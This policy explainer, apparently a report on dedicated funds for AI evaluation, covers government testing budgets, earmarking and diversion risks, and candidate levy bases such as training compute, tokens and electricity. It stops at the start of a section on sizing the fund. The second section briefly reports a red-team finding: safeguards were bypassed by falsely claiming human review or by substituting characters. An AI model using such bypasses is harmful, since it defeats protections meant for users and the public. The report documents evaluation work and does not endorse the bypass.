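# Dedicated Funds for AI Evaluation: Raising the Money and Protecting It from Diversion

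## Who pays for AI evaluation now and what a dedicated fund would change

A dedicated fund for AI evaluation is an account that a government fills by charging AI developers and reserves by law for testing AI systems. Evaluation covers tests for dangerous capabilities, unsafe behaviour or weak safeguards, before or after a model or system is released. Most government spending comes from general revenue, which legislators divide up again every year, whereas the revenue in a dedicated fund is set aside for one use. Governments have run such funds for decades for purposes such as roads, harbours and nuclear waste, and in the past few years researchers and legislators have proposed them for AI.

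Two government bodies do much of the public testing. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading systems before release, informs policymakers about new capabilities and risks, and pays for research into solutions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, does similar work with more emphasis on national security. It tests, for instance, whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether a foreign model contains a backdoor. Testing also includes attacking a model's safeguards. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic's earlier work with CAISI showed that a user could get past safety mechanisms by claiming that human review had taken place or by substituting characters. Anthropic then patched both weaknesses.

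Evaluating a model takes skilled people and a lot of computing. Running a standard benchmark is easy by comparison, but according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, testers must also adjust the software around a model until it performs its best, then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to learn whether it solved a problem or got the answer by brute force. In July 2026 the UK institute warned that cheap tests can understate what a model could do in a cyberattack, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). An evaluator short of money can therefore report that a model is safer than it is.

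### Four sources of money

Evaluators now draw on annual appropriations, on payments from the developers they assess, on philanthropy and on voluntary industry pools.

An appropriation is a law that permits a public body to spend public money. CAISI depends on annual appropriations, which, unlike standing ones, lapse unless the legislature renews them. It had about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year, which ended on 30 September. According to IFP, $10 million of that came from appropriations and the rest was a share of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over 2025 and 2026. That fund exists to help federal agencies replace old computer systems.

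The $15 million combines an appropriation that could turn out smaller than its stated amount with a loan that may have to be repaid in full. The statement that accompanied the 2026 appropriations, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*, gave CAISI "up to $10,000,000" but set aside "no less than $55,000,000" for AI research at its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On the loan, MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* notes that in February 2024 the agency running the modernisation fund set a minimum repayment of 50% for new investments, and that since May 2025 it has given priority to full repayment.

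The newest figure is lower. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, puts the centre's funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. This excludes the loan, whose two-year span ended in September. The report also uses the centre's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This is its third name since 2023, and most of the literature still uses CAISI.

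Britain also pays its institute out of general revenue, but it provides more money and plans further ahead. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025), which then housed the institute, planned £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the four years to 2029/30. It described this as money to maintain current operations, though a flat sum buys less each year as prices rise. In October 2026 HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million without specifying which years it would cover (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If the institute spent that money evenly over the three years from 2027/28, its budget would reach £100 million a year.

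Developers are the second source of funding. They test their own models, and some also hire outside assessors. On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with the White House under which an independent external auditor or evaluator should check each company's controls on its frontier models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements; President Trump called it morally binding. An assessor has a reason to please a client that chooses and pays it. Some reformers want the assessor to be an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that government licenses or designates to assess AI developers or systems.

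Philanthropy supports much of the non-profit work in the field. METR, a Californian non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, relies largely on donations. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is among the biggest grant-makers in AI safety. It funds testing and is also the primary funder of Transformer, an AI policy publication whose reporting on CAISI appears below. A pending US bill, the EPIC Act, would create a NIST Foundation through which companies and philanthropies could support government evaluators such as CAISI. IFP favours the bill but expects the foundation to pay for fellowships and partnerships, with appropriations still covering the core work.

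Voluntary industry pools are the newest of the four. The UK institute's Alignment Project has over £27 million for some 60 research projects, including £5.6 million from OpenAI and a contribution from Microsoft, according to the government announcement *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The money goes to alignment research, which seeks to make AI systems act as their makers intend, so little or none of it pays for tests of commercial models. A more ambitious pool may follow, as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The companies have modelled it on FINRA, the private body that regulates US stockbrokers, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards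 Authority for Frontier AI*. However, US brokers who deal with the public have to join FINRA and pay its fees, while an AI company could presumably leave the new body.

Public funding for AI evaluation is small relative to the work. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 model assessments, some of them on unreleased systems, and every major US frontier developer had agreed to give it early access. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the British institute had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff in July 2026, in a count that included the loan on the American side. Yet even the British funding is small next to the budgets of the companies being tested, the largest of which spend billions of dollars a year. In October, HM Treasury announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would give a new British biosecurity laboratory up to £200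 million in credits for the use of their models. That is more than three years of the AI Security Institute's planned funding of £60 million a year, although the credits surely cost the companies less than their face value.

### How a dedicated fund works

Fuel tax is a familiar example of dedicated funding. The US federal government charges 18.4 cents on each gallon of petrol and spends nearly all of the proceeds on roads and public transport. Collecting the tax and spending it on roads takes four steps, and an AI evaluation fund would need the same steps.

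The government first imposes a levy, which is any compulsory charge on a defined group or activity, whatever the law calls it. A tax, such as the charge on petrol, is a levy that the payer owes without getting any particular service in return. A fee pays for a service to the payer, as a bridge toll does, or for the cost of regulating the payer. A cost-recovery fee raises only what a regulator spends on a stated task. For AI, much of the discussion concerns a levy on training compute, the total computing work that goes into training a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

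The revenue then goes into an account under an earmark, a legal requirement that revenue from a given source go to a given purpose. A trust fund is a separate account in which the government records earmarked revenue. Congress can change the terms of the US Highway Trust Fund, which receives the fuel tax, by passing another law. The word "trust" misleads people because when a parent leaves money in trust for a child, the trustee must follow the terms and cannot rewrite them.

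An agency cannot spend the money in the account without permission, which in the US federal system means an appropriation or a similar grant of authority from Congress. If the permission is standing, the agency can spend whatever the levy brings in. If it is annual, legislators decide each year how much to release, and the programme can go without money even when the account is full.

The last step is paying for the work. For roads, the federal Department of Transportation reimburses states for work on approved projects. An AI fund could pay government testers, private verification organizations, or researchers who build new tests. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes a version in which a single administrator handles every step. Companies would pay for verification but would not choose their evaluator or influence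 the result. The "ring-fenced" administrator would have explicit authority to collect, keep, allocate and spend the money. A publicly accountable body would approve its budget and fees, and an independent auditor would publish a review of its account each year. This arrangement is modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit that inspects the auditors of US listed companies, collects fees from the companies and from broker-dealers, and answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

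Things can go wrong at each step, and roads again provide the easiest examples. Diversion is the use of dedicated revenue, openly or in effect, for something other than its stated purpose. A state diverts fuel tax dedicated to roads if it spends the money on schools, or if it leaves the money unspent to make the general budget look healthier. A sweep is a transfer of the fund's balance into the general budget. A lockbox is an earmark with added legal barriers, in statute or in a constitution, against spending the money on anything else. Some US states protect fuel tax this way in their constitutions.

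Substitution is harder to spot, because it can happen even when the whole levy is spent as intended. Suppose a new fuel tax raises $100 million for roads, and the legislature then cuts $100 million of general money from the road budget. The accounts show $100 million of fuel tax going to roads, but total road funding hasn't changed. A maintenance-of-effort rule is meant to prevent this by letting the government collect or spend the levy only if general funding stays above a set baseline.

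### What such a fund promises, and the doubts

Advocates say a dedicated fund would give AI evaluation steady money and distance from yearly politics. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) give three reasons to tax AI, which are to discourage harm, redistribute gains and fund oversight. They argue that monitoring, auditing and enforcement all need money that is hard to find, and that a tax on the sector would supply it steadily.

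Current funding for AI evaluation is not steady. The White House requested $27 million for CAISI in 2027, a House committee advanced a bill (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026) that would authorize $20 million, and a draft of a broader bill included $100 million. An authorization only allows Congress to appropriate money later. The modernisation fund that lent CAISI money received $1 billion from Congress in 2021 and $5 million in 2026. Britain's four-year plan is firmer, but DSIT asked readers to treat its figures "as a guide" and kept the freedom to move money between programmes. In July 2026 a new government disbanded the department, Computer Weekly reported, and a member of the House of Lords complained that the reorganisation would take twelve months, or about three generations of frontier models.

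Whether a levy would provide steadier funding depends on what it taxes. A fuel tax is spread across millions of drivers who buy fuel every week, but a tax on training compute would fall on a handful of companies, and its revenue could rise or fall sharply with their plans.

The case for independence rests on events at CAISI. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. By November its officials were reporting informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Some people the AP spoke to feared politics would influence the findings. Others thought closeness to the president might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

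A dedicated fund would have prevented little of this, because the administration acted through appointments, publication and lines of reporting, which an earmark does not control. A fund would remove one source of pressure, the threat of a smaller budget next year. This matters to evaluators who may have to report unwelcome results, but Transformer's article is right that money alone would not give CAISI authority, since neither companies nor other agencies have any legal duty to act on its findings.

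Sceptics of dedicated funds often object that the government takes the money anyway. In 2024, for example, Congress took back $100 million that it had already appropriated to the modernisation fund. This shows that a separate account does not stop a legislature from taking its money back, although it was not diversion in the strict sense, because the money came from general revenue and no levy-payer had a claim on it.

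The other reply is that the new money replaces the old. If a levy brought in $50 million and Congress then dropped CAISI's $10 million appropriation, evaluators would gain $40 million. If the levy brought in only $10 million, they would gain nothing, and developers would simply be paying a bill the Treasury used to pay. British ministers would be more tempted to cut existing funding, since they could save £60 million a year.

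### No levy on training compute yet

No jurisdiction appears to have enacted a levy on training compute and reserved the proceeds for safety work. New York comes closest, with an assessment on large AI developers that pays for their oversight but is not based on how much computing they use. Much of the activity in Faivre and Cen's July 2026 survey concerns other kinds of AI taxes and funds. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly's proposed AI Horizon Fund would spend contributions from technology firms on workers, infrastructure and environmental repair. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax that takes account of data centres' energy use.

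A levy could be easier to pass in the US because, as Faivre and Cen point out, Congress can pass tax measures through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. The rules protecting the money might be harder to pass this way, because senators can strike from a reconciliation bill any provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental.

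Virginia's lawmakers have gone further than Congress by approving what Faivre and Cen believe is the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. A building's meter measures only total use, so the tax applies to electricity for video streaming as well as AI training.

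## Choosing what to charge: training compute and the alternatives

Every levy has a base, the quantity the government multiplies by a rate to calculate the bill. For petrol the base is gallons, and for Virginia's data centres it is electricity. Proposals to fund AI safety work often start from training compute, largely because governments already use it to identify models that need closer scrutiny. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP) as the emerging standard. Only a few companies can train at that scale, and they do so once or twice a year, so a levy on such runs would exempt almost the whole software industry.

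### How a levy on training compute would work

The simplest design charges only for computing above the threshold:

levy = rate × (training compute − threshold)

A developer owes nothing at or below the threshold and is charged only for the operations above it, so the bill rises smoothly from zero. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations and the rate is $1 million for every 10^25, a figure chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy. A developer that uses 3 × 10^26 operations on a model's original training run and another 10^26 on later training is 3 × 10^26 over the threshold and owes $30 million. If the law instead charged for the whole run once it passed the threshold, a developer slightly over would owe about $10 million and one slightly under would owe nothing, so developers would cluster just below the threshold.

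Legislators also have to define training. California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, counts the computation used in the original run and in any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) or other material modification by the developer. Without that rule, a company could stop the original run at 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the law's threshold of 10^26, and do the remaining training as fine-tuning.

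Counting later training causes problems for companies that build products on someone else's model. Faivre and Cen point out that almost all of these companies train the model a little more, and that a charge on any training would push them towards unmodified models. Billing each company only for the computing it adds itself would solve this. A start-up that adapts a giant open model would then fall far below the threshold and owe nothing.

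Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. The model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed, and making an attempt is the same operation as answering a customer. A log that separates training from use could easily record those attempts as use. Legislators would also need rules for abandoned runs and for computing used to produce artificial training data. They would also have to choose between a threshold for each model and one for each developer's yearly total. Under a per-model threshold, a company could train two models at 9 × 10^25 each and pay nothing.

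Some legislators might want to exempt compute used for safety research, but they would struggle to check companies' claims about how much qualifies. For example, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety relied on best-effort labels for a single week.

The developer would file the return, because only the developer knows what each job was for. An auditor could then compare the return with the records of the cloud company that rented out the chips. Cloud companies track usage down to the chip-hour, as Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, notes. According to Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, they also record whether a job was training or inference, meaning the running of a finished model to answer requests. The auditor would turn chip-hours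 into operations like this:

operations = chip-hours × 3,600 × rated speed per second × share of that speed achieved

A chip's rated speed needs a legal definition. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) lists the maximum speed of Nvidia's H100 chip as 133.8 trillion operations a second and assumes the chip might reach half of that. Nvidia rates the same chip about seven times higher, at roughly 990 trillion, for the matrix multiplications that make up most of AI training. At half of the higher rating, 10^26 operations take about 56 million chip-hours, or 26,000 chips running for three months, which is hard to hide from a cloud provider.

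The check is much weaker when the developer owns the data centre, as Google does. Irwin and colleagues would put the same record-keeping duties on the combined company, but its logs, like its tax return, would come from the company itself. An auditor would have to rely instead on chip purchases, electricity bills, or the international registry of advanced chips that some researchers have proposed but nobody has built.

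### Comparing the bases

Five questions help compare training compute with the alternatives as a base for the charge. Can a tax office measure the base from existing records? How easily can a payer shrink or move it on paper? Is the revenue steady? Does the charge ultimately fall on the developer's shareholders, its customers or somebody else? What does the charge discourage?

| Base | Measurability | Main way to avoid it | Income | Who probably bears it | What it discourages |
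|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Good in rented data centres, weaker in a developer's own | Train abroad, or shift computing into use | Lumpy, from few payers | Developers' shareholders at first | Large training runs |
| Tokens sold | Poor if the tax office must count them | Run an open model in-house | Grows with use | Mostly customers | Using AI |
| AI revenue | Good for AI specialists, poor for conglomerates | Relabel sales or route them through affiliates | Grows with sales | Customers and shareholders | Selling AI services |
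| Chips | Good, because few firms make them | Buy or use chips abroad | Follows investment booms | Data-centre operators, perhaps chipmakers | Building capacity |
| Data-centre electricity | Very good, but includes non-AI use | Build elsewhere | Fairly steady | All the data centre's customers | Energy use |
| Auctioned permits | Same as training compute | Split up training runs | Swings with the permit price | Developers | Large or risky runs |
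| Flat charge per developer | Very good once the threshold is settled | Stay under the threshold | Steady while the payers remain | Developers' shareholders | Crossing the threshold |

Most of the AI tax literature of 2025 and 2026 grew out of an older debate about taxing robots. It mainly addresses the risk that governments will lose revenue as machines replace workers who pay tax on their wages, rather than how to pay for oversight. In *SSRN Review & Roundup*, Eyal (2026) reviews a law article by Assaf Harpaz and says that the US tax system is particularly vulnerable because it relies so heavily on income from work. Others want the public to own part of the industry. Faivre and Cen cite a proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz under which AI firms would pay tax in shares. ITEP, a US tax policy institute, sorts the options before Congress into fairer distribution, remedies for specific harms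 and public stakes in AI companies, with no separate category for funding oversight.

The longest list of options is *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group. It includes ten taxes on data centres, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and products, four on automation and five general reforms. Training compute does not appear in any of the 34 headings. The closest are a cloud computing tax, a tax on computer equipment and a token tax. Ramzanali recommends no single option and says that if policymakers fail to tax AI, it will not be for lack of choices.

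All of this is useful for an evaluation fund, but such a fund needs far less money. A tax meant to replace lost wage taxes would need to raise a noticeable share of national income, while CAISI runs on $10 million a year. A tax base too small or awkward to replace wage taxes might still work well for funding evaluation.

### Tokens

AI companies commonly charge business customers by the token, a chunk of text that is often a word or part of one. Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge at the point of sale. At a 10% rate, a provider that bills $1 would owe the government ten cents.

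They prefer a tax on tokens to a tax on FLOP because the amount of computation is an unstable measure of what AI is worth. Suppose a model's maker halves the number of operations it needs to write 1,000 tokens of code for a website. The code still replaces as much human work, and a tax on tokens would raise as much as before, but a tax on operations would raise only half as much. They also like that a charge at the point of sale gives money to countries that use AI but host few data centres.

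The example assumes that the government charges a fixed sum per token, but Irwin and colleagues define their tax as a percentage of the bill. If competition forced the provider to pass on its savings, the bill would halve and so would the tax. A percentage would be easier to administer because a tax office could work from invoices and barely count tokens, but the token tax would then be a sales tax on AI services.

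Tokens are hard to count. The same sentence breaks into different numbers of tokens in different models and languages. A provider can also under-report the count, swap in a cheaper model, or generate reasoning that an auditor never sees. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) quotes the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asking how anyone would identify one token.

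Irwin and colleagues propose a three-stage audit. First, the cloud company checks the provider's count against its own logs without looking inside the model. If that fails, the tax office charges a standard rate for that type of model, a method borrowed from Norway's treatment of oil companies. As a last resort, auditors inspect how the model generates its output. They concede that the first two stages remain unsolved, so a government starting today would need the intrusive third stage. Their comparison of taxes nevertheless rates tokens and FLOP equally high for auditability. Elsewhere they accept that FLOP may be easier to audit, which is more convincing than the equal rating.

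A company with some technical skill can easily avoid the charge by downloading an open model and running it on its own machines. Irwin and colleagues call this a core problem and hope that chip-level monitoring will solve it. A worse gap for an evaluation fund is that a developer that keeps a model for internal use sells no tokens from it, even if it is the developer's most capable model and the one that most needs testing.

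Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would close part of the gap by charging for both tokens and the computing power behind training and use. In an opinion article, he argues that measuring both would keep companies from gaming the token count. He would charge providers rather than consumers, with a higher rate for AI used by big corporations, to make replacing workers more expensive. Irwin and colleagues would instead exempt sales to businesses. They follow the economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026), who want to leave production undisturbed and argue in a Brookings Institution analysis that a token tax is sound only when it falls on final consumers.

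A token tax adds to a provider's costs on every sale, so the provider has good reason to raise its price. Customers would therefore pay much of the tax, and Irwin and colleagues worry about users who can barely afford the service.

### Revenue

Revenue appears in a company's accounts, so a tax office can measure it without a technical audit. Companies also earn revenue before they make a profit. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they aren't profitable, which rules out profit as a base for a fund that needs money now.

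The bill that Casar introduced with two colleagues, U.S. Congress' *To impose a tax on artificial intelligence token usage*, would base the tax on both tokens and revenue. It would also create a Work Protection Administration, and the money would go to jobs. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is higher, with the rates rising as unemployment rises above 5%. Charging the higher of the two gives companies less to gain from manipulating either one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from model use and called it reasonable, although it was not in his economic interest.

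AI revenue is hard to identify at companies that do many things. When a search engine answers a question with AI and shows an advertisement beside it, nobody can say how much of the advertising income is AI revenue. Faivre and Cen expect firms to relabel what AI revenue they can or split into specialised companies. The House bill tries to limit this by counting certain transactions with affiliates. Faivre and Cen also suggest charging firms as AI companies if they market their products as AI, but firms would soon respond by making fewer AI claims in their advertising.

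These disputes matter less for a small evaluation fund than for a national tax. The government could charge only developers above the compute threshold, and if the rate were a fraction of a percent, disputing which products count would rarely be worth the legal fees.

### Chips and data centres

Chips are easy to count because they are physical objects. Ramzanali lists a tax on computer equipment and a tariff or export fee on AI chips, paid by data-centre operators, importers and exporters. A handful of companies design the advanced chips, so a tax office would have few accounts to monitor. But a buyer pays only once for a chip that then trains models, serves customers or simulates the weather for years. Chips already installed would go untaxed, and developers could rent others abroad. Revenue would rise sharply during a building boom and collapse when it ended.

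Korinek and Lockwood give another reason to charge the makers of compute. If chipmakers earn monopoly profits, a tax on those profits raises money without discouraging production, because they would keep selling chips even if they earned less. This supports a tax on excess profits. A fixed charge on each chip is less well targeted, and buyers may end up paying it.

Electricity is the easiest base to measure. In Jacobs's *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*, Senator Warren describes an excise that grows with a data centre's energy use. Bornstein and Bedi mention an earlier proposal to charge 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour and object that such a tax would treat clean and dirty power alike and encourage companies to move.

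Virginia has already faced the second problem. TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026) explains that legislators kept the state's sales tax exemption for data-centre equipment when they imposed the electricity tax. The state therefore taxes data centres' electricity use while still subsidising their construction.

Senator Ron Wyden's proposal would tax a third measure, the gross receipts of data-centre operators, at a low single-digit rate. The Democratic staff of the Senate Finance Committee (2026) say that the tax would fall mainly on "those causing the data center boom and most able to pay". That is possible where the largest companies run data centres for themselves, but a company has no receipts from serving itself, so the law would have to impute some. An operator that rents space to others would probably add the tax to the rent. Public Citizen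 (2026), a consumer advocacy group, asked the committee to add a federal excise tax on energy use.

Wyden's plan may advance in Congress. In *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026), the law firm Akin notes that he will chair the Senate Finance Committee in 2027, but thinks Congress is more likely to remove existing tax breaks than to pass the whole package.

Data centre spending can be hard to forecast. TechRadar's *‘They seem to have more money than God’* reports that Ohio expected its sales tax exemption for data centres to cost $136 million in 2026 but lost $1.6 billion. A levy on the same purchases would have raised nearly twelve times its forecast. Evaluators might welcome an error in that direction, but revenue this unpredictable can also fall far short.

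Like Virginia's, all the other data-centre taxes would be a flawed way to fund evaluation, because customers who have nothing to do with AI would help pay for tests on a few companies' models.

### Auctioned permits

Under a permit scheme, the government decides how much computing to allow and lets the market set the price. Christoph, writing for the World Economic Forum, proposes one modeled on the European carbon market. A regulator would define which training runs are high-stakes, cap the total computing available for them in a given period, and auction tradable permits in units of compute. Random audits and rising penalties would make cheating cost more than buying permits.

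Christoph then weights the permits by risk. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards, and the developer would need more or fewer permits depending on the result. For a run of 2 × 10^26 operations, a developer with a multiplier of 0.5 would need permits for 10^26, and one with a multiplier of 1.5 would need them for 3 × 10^26. This is the only one of the bases that directly rewards a developer for being safer. The auction money could pay for audits and evaluation, especially in countries that lack them.

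Evaluators who set the multipliers and are also funded by the auction would have a conflict of interest, because they'd gain from finding developers risky. Developers would press for low multipliers to save money. Auction income could also swing widely. Christoph recalls that European regulators issued too many carbon permits at first and the price crashed. An auction for frontier training might have six participants, compared with thousands in the carbon market.

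Bornstein and Bedi propose a trading scheme that would raise no money for evaluators. It would cap the power that companies use for inference but exempt training, because they fear that a cap there would harm research. Companies would get their allowances free, because Bornstein and Bedi expect them to move abroad if they had to buy allowances. Each company's allowance would be its output, measured in FLOP, multiplied by an efficiency benchmark and an adjustment factor. Companies that use less power per operation than the benchmark could sell their spare allowances.

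The paper proves that companies in such a market perform fewer operations than they otherwise would, assuming each company's allowance is fixed. Under the proposed allocation rule, however, a company that computes more qualifies for a bigger allowance, which cancels some of the incentive to compute less. The scheme would still reward efficient hardware, which is closer to its environmental purpose.

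### A flat charge on each covered developer

The simplest option is to charge every developer above the threshold the same fee. The tax office needs to know only whether each company has crossed 10^26, and for the largest developers nobody would dispute the answer. Faivre and Cen suggest fees on regulated firms as a natural way to fund regulators, and note that the US Food and Drug Administration pays for part of its tobacco regulation this way.

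A flat charge doesn't rise when a developer trains a bigger model or sells more, so it gives the developer no reason to do less of either. A company also can't easily pass it on in the price of each sale. The fund's income depends on the number of payers, so if two of eight merged, it would lose an eighth of its money.

The main weakness is fairness. A fee that the largest companies would hardly notice could stop a smaller one from training its first frontier model, and the largest companies might welcome that. Legislators could set the charge by revenue band. This would bring back some of the accounting problems, but in a milder form, because a company would only have to show which band it belongs in.

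### The case against charging compute

Economists' main objection to a levy on training compute is that compute is an input to production. Korinek and Lockwood class it with capital that firms can build more of, like machinery. They rely on a result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees (1971), who showed that a government able to tax final consumption should generally not tax inputs, because doing so distorts how firms produce and makes the economy poorer. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax a consumer's chatbot subscription but not AI development, the activity a training levy charges. Their shorter article, *The future of tax policy* (2026), compares a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's economic advisory council, and the article states that the company had no part in the analysis.

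Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* develops the same point from a libertarian position. It argues that governments tax cigarettes to make people smoke less, but "Computing is not a vice", and raising its price would hold back medical research, translation and engineering as well as the tax's intended target. The Tax Foundation also prefers broad taxes on consumption to special taxes on AI. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, found that the wish for a neutral tax code was a common theme among experts across the political spectrum.

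These arguments are strong against financing a government from compute but much weaker against a small levy. Korinek and Lockwood themselves say that the economic cost of a tax tends to grow with the square of its rate, so a 0.1% charge would do about one ten-thousandth of the damage of a 10% charge. Reason's argument concerns a tax on every unit of AI computation, whereas a levy that applied only above 10^26 would not charge the translator or the medical researcher, though developers might pass on some of its cost. These arguments would regain their force if legislators later raised the rate to fund other things.

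A separate objection is that compute is a poor proxy for harm. Christoph, who wants to regulate through compute, acknowledges, "Compute is not harm". A small model trained on dangerous biology might worry an evaluator more than a huge one trained on film scripts. Faivre and Cen say that thresholds based on training compute or model size are brittle, and they expect companies to restructure to get around them.

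This is a serious fault in a tax meant to price danger, but a levy that pays for testing needs only a rough guide to which companies create the work. Faivre and Cen suggest frontier training compute as one possible marker. Even for this purpose it is imprecise, because a modest round of extra training can give a model new skills that require new tests while adding almost nothing to the developer's bill.

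The remaining objection is that training can move abroad. A training run serves no customers while it is under way, so developers can put it wherever chips and power are available, and a levy gives them one more reason to choose another country. Wyden faces the same problem with data centres. Nextgov's *Senate Finance panel’s top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers* (2026) reports that his plan would apply a withholding tax to payments US taxpayers make to use certain data centres. It also mentions proposals by Blue Origin and SpaceX to put data centres in orbit.

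A government could charge a compute levy when a developer offers a model in the country, and base the bill on the compute used to train it, even if the training took place abroad. Developers could then avoid the levy only by staying out of that market, which few would do over a small charge. Audits of training done abroad would be weaker, however, because foreign cloud companies would hold the logs. A model that the developer never sold would also escape the levy, unless the law covered domestic companies' training worldwide.

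### Whether the base would last

A levy on compute would raise less money if better algorithms reduced the compute developers need, and the threshold magnifies this effect. The developer in the earlier example used 4 × 10^26 operations and owed $30 million. If it learned to build an equally capable model with half the compute, the amount above the threshold would fall from 3 × 10^26 to 10^26 operations, and its bill would fall to $10 million. A second halving would reduce the bill to zero, but the model would still need just as much testing.

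So far developers have used efficiency gains to train bigger models. Bornstein and Bedi cite figures showing that the energy used to train frontier models has grown by a factor of 2.4 each year since 2020, even as efficiency constantly improved. They also report that Google cut emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold while total AI emissions kept rising with demand. On this evidence, the base for the charge is more likely to grow than shrink in the next few years. Legislators might then find that ordinary models pass a threshold that only a few once exceeded.

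But developers do economise when computing is scarce. US export controls limited the chips that Chinese companies could buy, and Bornstein and Bedi argue that this drove DeepSeek to match frontier models at a fraction of the training and running costs. A levy would have to be very high to have a comparable effect.

The more immediate threat to a levy on training is the shift of computing from training to use, which the levy would miss entirely. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that an average request to a large model takes about 8 × 10^14 operations, and that OpenAI handles some 2.5 billion requests a day. Over a year that comes to roughly 7 × 10^26 operations, already close to the 10^27 they give for the largest training runs. They describe the estimate as conservative because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, use more.

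Training and inference compute are also partly interchangeable. A developer can often get better answers either by training a larger model or by using more inference compute on a smaller one. If only training is charged, developers will shift some of their computing to inference. Extending the levy to inference would prevent this, but it would turn a charge on a few training runs into a charge on everyone's use of AI, which would largely justify complaints that the levy taxes productivity.

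### Changing behaviour or raising money

Some advocates want a compute levy to slow down risky training, and others want it to pay for tests. One levy can't do both well. Faivre and Cen write that a tax meant to change behaviour needs a base that the payer can still reduce. A levy that pays for tests needs a base that the payer won't reduce.

Bornstein and Bedi's model shows how the two aims collide. In it, a company weighs the better performance that comes from more computing against the cost. Call its own cost per operation *a* and the price of a permit *b*. The company then chooses this amount of computing:

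x = (k / (a + b))^(1 / (k + 1))

Here *k* describes how quickly extra computing improves the model. A levy of *b* per operation would affect the choice in the same way as a permit price, so the formula covers both. If *k* and *a* are both 1, a company that pays no levy uses 1 unit of computing. If the levy equals the company's own cost, it uses 0.71 units, and the government collects 29% less than a forecast based on the old level. If the levy is three times the company's cost, computing falls by half and the government collects 1.5 instead of the forecast 3. Revenue still rises with the rate, because companies in the model cannot train elsewhere. If they could train abroad cheaply, a high enough rate would bring in less than a low one. A levy that deterred every run above the threshold would raise nothing, though evaluators would still have all the existing models to test.

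There is a reasonable case for using the charge as a deterrent. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* models how a frontier lab should divide its computing, and finds that a regulator who counts the risk of catastrophe would free computing for extra safety work by trimming research rather than by rationing customers further. By analogy, that favours a charge on training over a charge on tokens. But the paper acknowledges that this result can reverse under different assumptions about the value of customers' use or the productivity of safety research.

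The better way to pay evaluators is a low charge on something developers won't give up. Training compute is then most useful for deciding who pays, since a threshold of 10^26 operations singles out the companies whose models need the most testing. A flat or revenue-graded charge can decide how much each one pays. This avoids metering every operation and keeps income from falling by two-thirds when an algorithm improves. It also gives a company already well above the threshold no reason to move computing from training to use.

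A levy that varies with compute could work like a cost-recovery fee. The government would fix the total it needs and divide it among developers according to their share of the compute above the threshold. If they all became twice as efficient, the fund's income would stay the same as long as at least one of them remained above the threshold. Developers' bills would vary instead, and a developer left alone above the threshold would owe the full amount.

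## Sizing the fund and setting the rate

A levy that pays for testing should raise about what the testing costs, so its designers have to start with a budget. Two Washington think tanks have published budgets for a larger CAISI. Both would fund it mainly through appropriations, but the cost would be about the same if developers paid.

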